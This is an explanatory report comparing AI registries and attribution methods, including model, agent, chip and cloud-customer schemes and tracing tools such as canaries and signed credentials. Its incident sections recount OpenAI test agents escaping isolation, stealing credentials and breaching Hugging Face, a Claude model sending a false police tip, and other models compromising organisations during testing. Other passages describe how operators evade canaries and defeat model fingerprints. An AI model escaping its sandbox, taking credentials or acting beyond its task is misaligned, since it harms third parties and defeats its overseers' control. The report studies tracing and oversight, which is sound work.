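The United States has no national registry of AI models. In July 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for one in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that the government needed to know which large models existed and who was building them before it could regulate them sensibly. McKernon and colleagues published their proposal the following year.

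President Biden adopted part of the idea in an executive order in October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect the weights to the Commerce Department. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The training threshold was ten times the EU's, so a developer would not have had to report a model trained with as many operations as the largest Llama 3.1.

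In September 2024 the department proposed making this a quarterly report. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had issued a final rule. The reports went only to the government and did not cover individual users.

States have since made their own rules. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to US$1 million per violation. The law creates a record of how developers behave, but it does not create a register that victims could use to identify who harmed them.

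Several federal bills would also produce more information about models. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set rules on what developers tell the public about their training data and algorithms. This information could interest a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books, but it wouldn't help investigators identify someone who used a model to run a scam.

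A bill from Senator Blackburn's office would require foreign AI developers to register and would create a public registry of them. Both provisions are in the part of the bill on liability, alongside a right to sue in federal court, so the registry probably has the same purpose as company registration. It might help an American sue a foreign developer over a defective product. If a customer caused harm by misusing the product, the registry would identify only the developer.

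### Senator Warner's list of agent providers

The most detailed American proposal for agents is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed the same day that its agents were behind an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, and Warner cited the incident. But the bill is mainly about competition and consumer protection. It would give people the right to have an agent of their choice shop, post or manage accounts for them on large platforms, and stop platforms from favouring their own agents.

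The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from Senator Warner's office (2026), would require any company that offers a "custodial user agent" to register with the FTC before its agents could use the special interfaces that large platforms would have to provide. A custodial user agent is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform on their behalf. A platform counts as large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

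Each entry is for a provider, so a company with a million customers would need only one registration, and the list would not show which customer's agent had defrauded someone. However, the draft also treats a person who runs an agent solely for himself as a provider, so his entry would name the operator if he registered and told the truth.

Providers could register by self-attestation, declaring that they meet the rules. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires registration before access but doesn't say that the evaluation must be finished first, so a dishonest provider might be able to operate for almost six months before anyone examined its claims. Platforms could still refuse access on security grounds, but they would have to explain why and give the provider a chance to fix the problem.

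The certification bodies would publish standards for agents and periodically check whether providers met them. A certified provider would be presumed to have complied with the law, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. This would prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but a certifier that charged providers would still depend on the industry for fees.

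The FTC could remove a provider from the list if the provider or one of its agents broke the rules, which include protecting users' data, following their instructions and not profiting at their expense. A platform could also block an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud or whose provider hadn't registered. Removal would be a serious threat to a company that depends on access to the big platforms, but less of a threat to a fraudster who could register again under another name, unless the FTC checked who was behind each new registration.

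Fines could also be large, because the FTC would have to count every affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule was US$53,088 per violation in 2025. At that rate, a provider that misused the data of 1,000 people could owe up to about US$53 million.

The draft's clause on logs may be the most useful for tracing. It would require agents to keep real-time records of what they did for a user and show them to the user on request, but it exempts records the user has told the agent to delete. This exemption protects ordinary customers' privacy, but it could also let a fraudster erase records linking him to the fraud. The draft also directs NIST, the government's standards agency, to find or develop standards for auditable records, which might narrow this gap.

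According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced bill keeps the main features, including registration before access, removal from the list and penalties per user. The firm notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a person's browser and use a platform as if they were that person. Such an agent wouldn't need the special interfaces, so its operator would have less reason to register. The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent acts without authorisation.

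Descriptions of the list's purpose differ. CyberScoop, a computer security news outlet, says people could use it to establish human ownership of agents. But the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Warner's office, says that registration would keep out malicious apps posing as tools for users. Its example is the personality quiz that harvested Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A separate summary from Senator Warner's office (2026) mentions approving new services quickly and curtailing those that violate consumers' trust. These are the aims of a product certification scheme. Platforms would use the list to decide whether to let an agent in, and any help in finding a culprit afterwards would be a by-product.

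The bill has not advanced far. Warner is its only sponsor, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, it will lapse and Warner would have to introduce it again.

Warner announced a companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, on the same day. It would require testing of the most advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Like the reports under Biden's order, these measures would provide the government with information about models, not their users.

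### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan is closer to a gun registry, because each entry would link an agent to a person. The country already gives residents a digital identity for signing contracts and dealing with the state online. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to let AI act on behalf of people, companies and organisations within defined limits. He said in the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* that it had to be clear "who is ultimately responsible".

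In *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026), the Estonian government's former chief information officer, explains that Estonia's plan would extend its existing system of identity and delegated authority to AI agents without making them legal persons. He rejects the suggestion in some headlines that the country was about to give software legal rights.

By October the government had drafted a law and narrowed its plan. A shared register would link each agent's code to a person, so authorities could check whom the agent was acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the first stage no longer included companies, and that each individual could register only one agent. The government would assess how this worked before going further.

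Registration would be voluntary, so running an unregistered agent would not be an offence. This makes it harder to achieve one of the plan's main aims, which is to let online services distinguish a person from software acting in that person's name. A woman with one agent for her shopping and another for her bank account could choose to register only one, and the other would carry no code. A missing code would therefore be poor evidence that a human had acted.

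The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. Its authentication and signatures would have to be about as secure as those of an Estonian ID card. An agent with weaker security than the card and broad authority from its owner could make the whole system less secure.

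Ansper's warning also matters for attribution. If a thief takes over a poorly protected agent and uses it to order goods, the register will correctly name the agent's owner, but the owner is a victim, as can happen when police trace a stolen pistol. Strong authentication would make this less likely, but a register can't provide it. It has to be part of the agent's software and the services the agent uses.

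Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what a registry entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*. The article covers a paper by an Estonian working group, which argues that the limits on an agent belong in the systems that receive its actions. For example, a bank's software could refuse to let any agent transfer more than a set amount, whoever it belonged to. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on a related project, described in its *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, that would let people authorise agents to apply for permits or submit documents to public services.

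Only the State Chancellery, and no ministry, had approved the draft by the deadline for comments. The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act and still needs parliament's approval, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business publication Деловые ведомости, reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

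China is building an identity system for agents too, the one that He and colleagues examine.

### Identities for the government's own agents

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the system to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said agencies had no unified way to establish what an agent was and control what it could do. His office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

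This would be an internal government registry, used to control which files and systems an agent may use, much as a staff pass controls which doors an employee can open. It could help investigators work out which agent had deleted a file, because the agencies control both the agents and the systems they work on. A victim of an agent on the open internet does not control both.

### Customers who rent compute

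Some proposals for compute concern the customers who rent chips, and others concern the chips themselves. The first kind relies on know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity before or during service. Banks have used these checks for decades to make money laundering harder.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies run similar checks, but only on customers renting enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. A student renting one chip would not be affected.

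In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The goal was to trace foreign hackers who rented American servers, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before investigators could get the records.

In January 2024 the department proposed requiring cloud companies to collect and verify a foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, and to record the internet addresses the customer used. The companies would also have to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Wilful violations could lead to criminal penalties under the law that also underlies many US sanctions. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

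Under this proposal, each cloud company would keep its own customer records. Investigators would first need to know which company's servers an attack came from, and could then ask that company for the customer's name. That makes it a tracing system rather than a registry, much like the American system for guns.

California nearly adopted its own checks through SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. Operators would also have had to log the internet address and time of each access, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. These records would have been more useful for tracing than anything in the model registries, but the rules would have covered very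 few customers. Someone using a small modified model to write scam messages, for example, would have needed far too little computing power to be covered.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Although the act wouldn't create a registry, cloud companies would need to know who their customers are to obey a ban on serving some of them.

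### Tracking the chips themselves

A registry of chips would look most like a registry of guns. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. If they complied, the registry would identify a chip's current holder even after several sales, which most American gun records do not.

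The main bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, has a narrower aim. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025 after reports that smugglers were getting advanced American chips into China. Exporters would have to ensure that the most powerful chips could verify their own location, and would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had ended up somewhere it wasn't allowed. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. Like Warner's bill, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has developed location software that customers can choose to install.

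Location checks could expose smuggling, as gun traces expose trafficking. If a company in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips and the chips start responding from China, investigators know which buyer to question. But the end user in the record would usually be the company running the data centre. If one of its customers rented a chip for an hour to generate illegal images, the record would show where the chip was and who owned it, but only the data centre's customer records could show who had rented it.

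### What each scheme is for

The table compares the main schemes by what an entry would identify and by the purpose that best fits its rules.

| Scheme | Entry identifies | Trigger | Who can see it | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification of large models | Model and developer | Training above 10^25 operations | Commission, with a public list | In force | Inform regulators |
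| EU high-risk database | Product and provider | Sale for a listed sensitive use | Mostly public | Postponement proposed in 2025 | Inform regulators and the public |
| China's filing system | Service and provider | Public service that could shape opinion | Regulator, with a public list | In force | Control what reaches the public |
| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Agent provider | Access to a large platform | FTC, with status checks planned | Bill in committee | Certify trustworthy products |
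| Estonia's agent code | Person behind an agent | Voluntary registration | Authorities | Bill approved by cabinet | Link actions to a person |
| US cloud customer rule | Foreign customer | Opening an account | Cloud company, and investigators on request | Proposed in 2024, not finalised under Biden | Trace misuse |
| Chip Security Act | Chip, location and end user | Export of an advanced chip | Exporter and Commerce Department | Bill introduced in 2025 | Detect smuggling |

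Only the cloud customer rule was designed mainly to trace misusers. Estonia's code has a similar aim, but because it is voluntary, it would mostly record people who are happy for the authorities to know about their agents. The Chip Security Act would trace chips, and the people it caught would be smugglers and dishonest buyers.

The model registries would be of little use to a detective. Someone investigating a scam written with a well-known chatbot already knows, or can easily find out, which company runs it. The detective needs the name of the person behind the account, which neither the EU's list nor the reports Biden required would have contained. Both schemes were meant to tell governments which powerful models existed and whether developers had tested them, so it would be unfair to call them failures for leaving out users' names.

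The registers already in force in Europe and China record the least about users. The American and Estonian schemes that would record users are not yet law. China does check users' identities, but it does so through the companies' own account records.

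## Can harm done with AI be traced to an account, a model or a machine?

When an agent running on a hosted model causes harm, the victim sees the act, but the provider holds the account logs. Matching the act to an account is hard because a break-in or scam message often contains nothing to identify even which company's model was used, and a provider may be serving millions of sessions at once.

Chocron and colleagues say investigators can already bridge this gap in individual cases, using server logs, payment records and court orders. They worry about the number of cases, because each one needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

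### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The best-documented example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July through a flaw in an internal software store. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

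Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. They could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but they didn't know which model it used, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. They reported the attack to law enforcement.

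OpenAI knew the agents were its own, but not that they had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked this activity to the hacking test but saw no connection to Hugging Face.

The link between the two investigations emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's software store. OpenAI announced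 its responsibility the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Chocron and colleagues cite the case because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. That is true, but the hostname was a clue. If Hugging Face had the hostname before 20 July and it pointed to its owner, a phone call could have confirmed the source sooner.

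OpenAI had earlier warnings too. On 27 June its staff traced a scan of the internal network to the same hacking test, and decided the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over the software store. Staff took the store offline, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

### Would a registry entry have shortened the search?

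A register of models would not have helped Hugging Face, which had no model name to look up. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It probably wouldn't have been on the EU's list, because the AI Act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available, but its entry would only have listed OpenAI as its maker.

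A register of agents works only if agents identify themselves. These agents used other people's credentials, and OpenAI had no reason to give them a public identity because it didn't expect them to reach the public internet.

A list of emergency contacts at the major AI companies might have been more useful, especially if the companies had a duty to search their records for evidence sent by a victim. Once Hugging Face had cancelled the stolen credentials, it could have safely sent them to a dozen companies and asked whether they appeared in any logs. OpenAI would have found them only if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

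Such a request from Hugging Face on 16 July would have saved at most four days. It would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, since the intrusion had ended on 13 July. But agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they took control of more of its research systems. An earlier warning might have prevented that.

### Marking what an agent reads

The stolen credentials connected the two investigations because the same strings of characters appeared in both. Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that creates such a match deliberately, using "canaries", distinctive pieces of content that an agent takes in and passes on to the model.

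Suppose an agent is running a romance scam, and one of its targets goes to the police. The protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a canary where the agent will read it. Here, an officer could take over the target's side of the conversation and mention a made-up reference code. If nobody can contact the agent directly, the officer has to predict where it will go next and plant the canary there.
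2. The officer notes when the agent read the canary, and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A provider that finds matches ranks them for review. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the police account details if they have the legal authority to demand them.

Agents do not have to be registered beforehand, and the police do not see other customers' conversations.

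A lexical canary is a distinctive sequence of characters, such as RMA-7T4Q19, that the provider searches for by exact match. Ordinary processing can destroy it, since speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly and an agent may leave it out when summarising a long conversation.

A semantic canary is content that the provider can recognise by its meaning, style or structure, whatever the exact wording. For example, the officer might write as an anxious person who keeps returning to the same topic. The provider searches its logs with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise such traits.

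Plenty of innocent customers are anxious, so a single trait identifies nobody. The officer therefore draws several traits at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret from the operator. A session counts as a match if the provider finds at least a minimum number of them. For conversations the list had 30 traits, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. If each trait appeared independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, the chance of an innocent one containing at least three of the chosen five would be:

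P(3 or more of 5) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

### How reliable are canaries?

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries on synthetic conversations, public web pages and 15 purpose-built hacking exercises. When the operator wasn't trying to hide, the search found every lexical canary planted in the conversations and in the exercises' server responses. Web pages were harder because agents often strip a page down before the model reads it. When another language model did the stripping, even the best-placed codes were sometimes lost, though each survived more than 60% of the time.

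The table shows results for semantic canaries when the officer plants five traits. The last two columns give the share of marked sessions the provider still found when the operator tried to evade detection, first without knowing the list of possible traits and then knowing it.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | Found, operator doesn't know the list | Found, operator knows the list |
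|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Even a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 innocent matches alongside the guilty one if 100,000 conversations were active in the time window. For web pages, there would be about 10,600. Under a stricter setting, with nine traits planted and six needed for a match, the false-match rate for conversations fell to 0.2%, or about 200 innocent matches in the same example, but the provider found only 79% of the marked conversations.

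A semantic canary therefore produces a list of suspect conversations. Repeating the test with fresh traits could shorten the list. If the results were independent, a 1.5% false-match rate would mean that only about one unrelated conversation in 300,000 matched three times in a row, while the one involved in the harm would do so about 90% of the time. The results probably aren't fully independent, because a long, varied conversation is likely to match many different sets of traits.

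The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, so the classifier had more to analyze. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

Evasion can also make an agent worse at its job, which is central to the argument that canaries can work against criminals. In hacking exercises with seven planted traits, when operators knew the list, evasion cut their agents' success rate from 31% to 9%. But with five traits, the setting in the table, their agents did slightly better than agents that made no attempt to evade, 25% against 21%. Each of those two figures comes from only 28 sessions, so the difference could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence that evasion makes agents perform worse. A fully informed operator could avoid every match, though at strict settings this meant giving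 up 43% of ordinary hacking sessions, 46% of web pages or 84% of conversations.

Searching takes little compute if the time window is narrow. In a benchmark on web material, the time needed to find a lexical canary grew in proportion to the number of sessions as that number rose from 2,000 to 13,000. Searching the text in the tokenised form that providers already store was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. A semantic search takes more compute because the provider has to run a classifier on every active session, or on the model's saved internal activity. Without a time window, the task is much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a company searching its own records for models that had reached the open internet.

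The protocol has limits that better classifiers won't remove. The agent must still be active after someone notices the harm, so there is time to plant a canary. The provider must also keep logs and search them honestly. At Hugging Face, the intrusion lasted about three days, and the provider was also the operator.

### Credentials that agents sign

An agent with a signed credential identifies itself as it acts. The agent's provider creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a website, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests this way since 2025.

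A valid signature of this kind shows the website that a request came from OpenAI's service, but doesn't identify the customer behind it. The website's owner can send OpenAI the signed request and ask it to look up the session. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that also identify the user who gave the agent its task and state what the agent may do. Estonia's agent code and the Chinese identity system that He and colleagues examine have a similar aim.

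Forging a signature without the secret key is practically impossible, so the main risk is that someone steals the key. This happened twice in the Hugging Face incident. Agents obtained a signing key for OpenAI's software store and used it to make themselves an administrator's credential. They also used signing material from Hugging Face to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. Both systems accepted the credentials and so misidentified who was using them.

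Signed credentials are most useful for tracing accidents. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service. If the agent signed its requests, that company could quickly find out whom to contact. A fraudster would rather send unsigned requests, and a website can't refuse them all without blocking ordinary people, whose browsers don't sign requests either.

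### Identifying the model

Models that run outside any provider leave no account logs, so technical evidence may reveal at most which model someone used. One way to identify the model is to watermark its text. The software running the model slightly favours certain words, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

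Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights instead, so that the model produces the pattern wherever it runs. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods and found that the watermarks weren't durable against changes people routinely make to downloaded models, such as further training, compression and merging with another model.

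Another kind of mark is a fingerprint, a secret question to which only the marked model gives a particular answer. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes adding 24,576 fingerprints to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without making it less useful. With that many, a developer could give each business customer a differently marked copy and work out who had leaked one.

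Fingerprints are much less reliable against someone determined to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely bypassed ten recently proposed schemes while keeping the models useful.

A model can also be identified without any deliberate mark, by testing whether it derives from another model. These tests have done well on ordinary models:

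- *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of 21 open-weight models, or 210 pairs. It correctly identified every pair in which the models were related.
- *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) needed only the models' answers. Across more than 600 models, it found 80–90% of those that derived from another, and 90–95% of the models it flagged really were derived.
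- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the fact that models remember recent training data better than older data. It tested more than 40 modified models for traces of the order in which the original model had seen its training data. In all but six cases, the chance of so close a match with an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less.

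In a search where few candidates are related, a smaller share of the flagged models would really be derived from the original. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models on a website derive from a stolen one, and that a test flags 85% of derived models but also 5% of unrelated ones. It would flag about 58 models, and only eight or nine would derive from the stolen one.

Identifying a model is like identifying a gun's make. If police seize a server, a derivation test might show that the model on it is a modified copy of a stolen one. If they have only a scam message, even a perfect test would lead only to the model's developer. A model registry could still help by keeping reference data for each model, so investigators wouldn't have to ask every developer separately.

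### Chips and cloud customers

Nvidia's advanced AI chips, from the H100 onward, each contain a unique secret key, which the chip can use to sign a report on its identity and configuration. An inspector could use these reports to confirm that a particular chip was in a data centre, or that it was the same chip an exporter had sold the year before.

But a model's output doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so the victim of a scam message has no serial number to give to police. A chip's identifier also doesn't show what the chip was computing. It helps mainly when investigators start with the hardware, for example in a smuggling case or after a raid on a data centre.

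Cloud records are more useful because investigators can find them by starting from the victim's server logs. These logs usually contain the internet address that an attack came from, and if the address belongs to a cloud company, that company can look up the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies can also estimate, without looking at a customer's data, how much computation the customer has used and whether it was used to train a model or run one. These estimates might help show that a suspect's account was used to train a large model, but they wouldn't connect the account to a particular scam.

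The customer that a cloud company names may also be a victim. OpenAI's agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for working inside Hugging Face. An investigator who traced the activity to Modal and asked for the customer's name would have learned only who owned the application, just as a gun trace can lead to someone whose gun was stolen in a burglary. The investigator would also have needed network records to find out who had connected to the application. OpenAI (2026) adds that the models passed material through public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, so the records of several more companies might have mattered.

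### When the provider finds the misuse first

Anthropic traced the espionage campaign run through Claude Code from the attackers' accounts to the victims. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The attackers had succeeded against a small number of their roughly thirty targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, so Claude's logs covered most of the campaign.

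Anthropic found the accounts by spotting the hacking in its own logs, without needing a canary or a registry. Identifying the people behind them was harder. The company said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it named no individuals, and security researchers complained that it had published no technical evidence that others could check. An account name is weak evidence against a spy agency, which can easily supply false documents. Stricter identity checks would probably have done more to inconvenience the attackers than to help investigators.

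A provider's records are also incomplete if an attacker uses more than one company's AI. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies using both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had logs of only part of that operation.

### A tip that nobody noticed

Neither the Philadelphia police nor Anthropic noticed at first that Claude had sent a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders. Claude wrote in the website's form that it might have information about a case, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dates the tip to 18 July and says that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received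 "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

The tip did little harm because a filter treated it as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). But this also meant that the police had no reason to investigate. The first link in the attribution chain had failed, and no registry could have repaired it. If the website had been set up to check for a signed credential, one might have repaired the link by showing at once that the sender was an AI model from Anthropic.

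Anthropic had already begun looking for incidents of this kind after OpenAI's announcement in July. It reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). People searching logs can find only what is within the scope of their search and what they know to look for, and this review, which Anthropic made public on 30 July, didn't uncover the tip submitted 12 days earlier.

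The delay also shows why it matters how long providers keep their logs. When customers build products on its models, OpenAI has by default kept the prompts and answers for up to 30 days. If one of those customers' agents had sent the tip and the police had asked about it 81 days later, OpenAI might already have deleted the record linking the tip to an account. AI providers' logs may never be needed decades later, as gun dealers' records can be, but providers have to keep them for longer than it takes someone to notice the harm.

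## Which misusers would remain outside an AI registry?

Keeping logs for longer helps only if a company logged the misuse and the logs can be traced to the person responsible. Some people run models on their own machines, where no provider keeps a log. Others use a hosted model through somebody else's account, so the logs would be traced to the account holder instead.

### Downloaded and modified models

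The largest gap would probably be people who run open-weight models privately. A registry entry for such a model would name its developer but not the people who have copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the hacking risks of advanced models doesn't appear to cover open ones.

The closest gun counterpart to an unregistered copy of an AI model is the privately made firearm, which no dealer has recorded. Somebody has to build each of those guns from parts, and each one police seize reduces the number in circulation. Copying a model takes only a download, however, and seizing one copy leaves all the others in circulation.

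A modified copy of a model resembles a gun with its serial number filed off, because further training can remove any identifying marks. The same training can also stop the model from refusing harmful requests, whereas filing off a serial number doesn't change how the gun shoots.

Nobody has counted how much misuse involves private copies. But Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

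However, not everyone who uses an open-weight model runs it privately. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has roughly three trillion parameters, according to the Kimi blog. Even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, the combined memory of about 19 Nvidia H100 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent chips or use a company that hosts the model. Chocron and colleagues include hosting companies among those that could trace an agent to an account.

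Smaller models are harder to keep track of. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI within a year.

Many people have good reasons to run a model privately, such as keeping confidential data off other companies' servers. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. Someone's absence from a provider's records is therefore poor evidence of bad intent.

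### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

Software usually gets access to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters tied to a customer's account. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that thieves can sell a stolen key or use the model for free with it, while their activity appears to come from the key's owner. A French-speaking activist hacker ran a campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker had 42 targets and got into the systems of at least 14. Anyone who looked up the accounts behind that campaign would have found the customers whose keys the hacker had stolen.

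The record for a stolen API key, like that for a stolen gun, leads to the victim of the theft. But the theft of a key is harder to notice, because the owner still has the key and the thief's requests are mixed in with the owner's. The owner may notice nothing until an unusually large bill arrives. However, the provider can cancel a stolen key in moments, which nobody can do with a stolen gun.

Detectives can ask the owner of an account who borrowed it, just as they can with a gun. But several people in different countries can use one account at the same time, so the owner's answer may not establish who sent a particular request.

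Accounts opened under false names are closer to straw purchases, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked hacking group using tools that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

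Stricter identity checks would make this more expensive, and Anthropic already requires some suspicious users to verify who they are. But Anthropic also describes a criminal group that got past identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later.

Resellers obtain access to a hosted model, often fraudulently, and pass on requests from their own customers. Their closest counterpart in the gun market is the unlicensed dealer, who also stands between the last reliable record and the user. Unlike that dealer, a reseller stays involved after the sale, because every request goes through it. According to Anthropic, resellers often save customers' exchanges with the model, sometimes to sell them as training data. If police seized a reseller's servers, they might learn about hundreds of users at once, which is more than the Oklahoma collector could tell agents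 about the buyers of his 30 guns.

Some users don't know whose model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Tracing the account details would have led to a false identity, and even a correct registry entry would have named Moonshot or its reseller rather than the person studying the footage.

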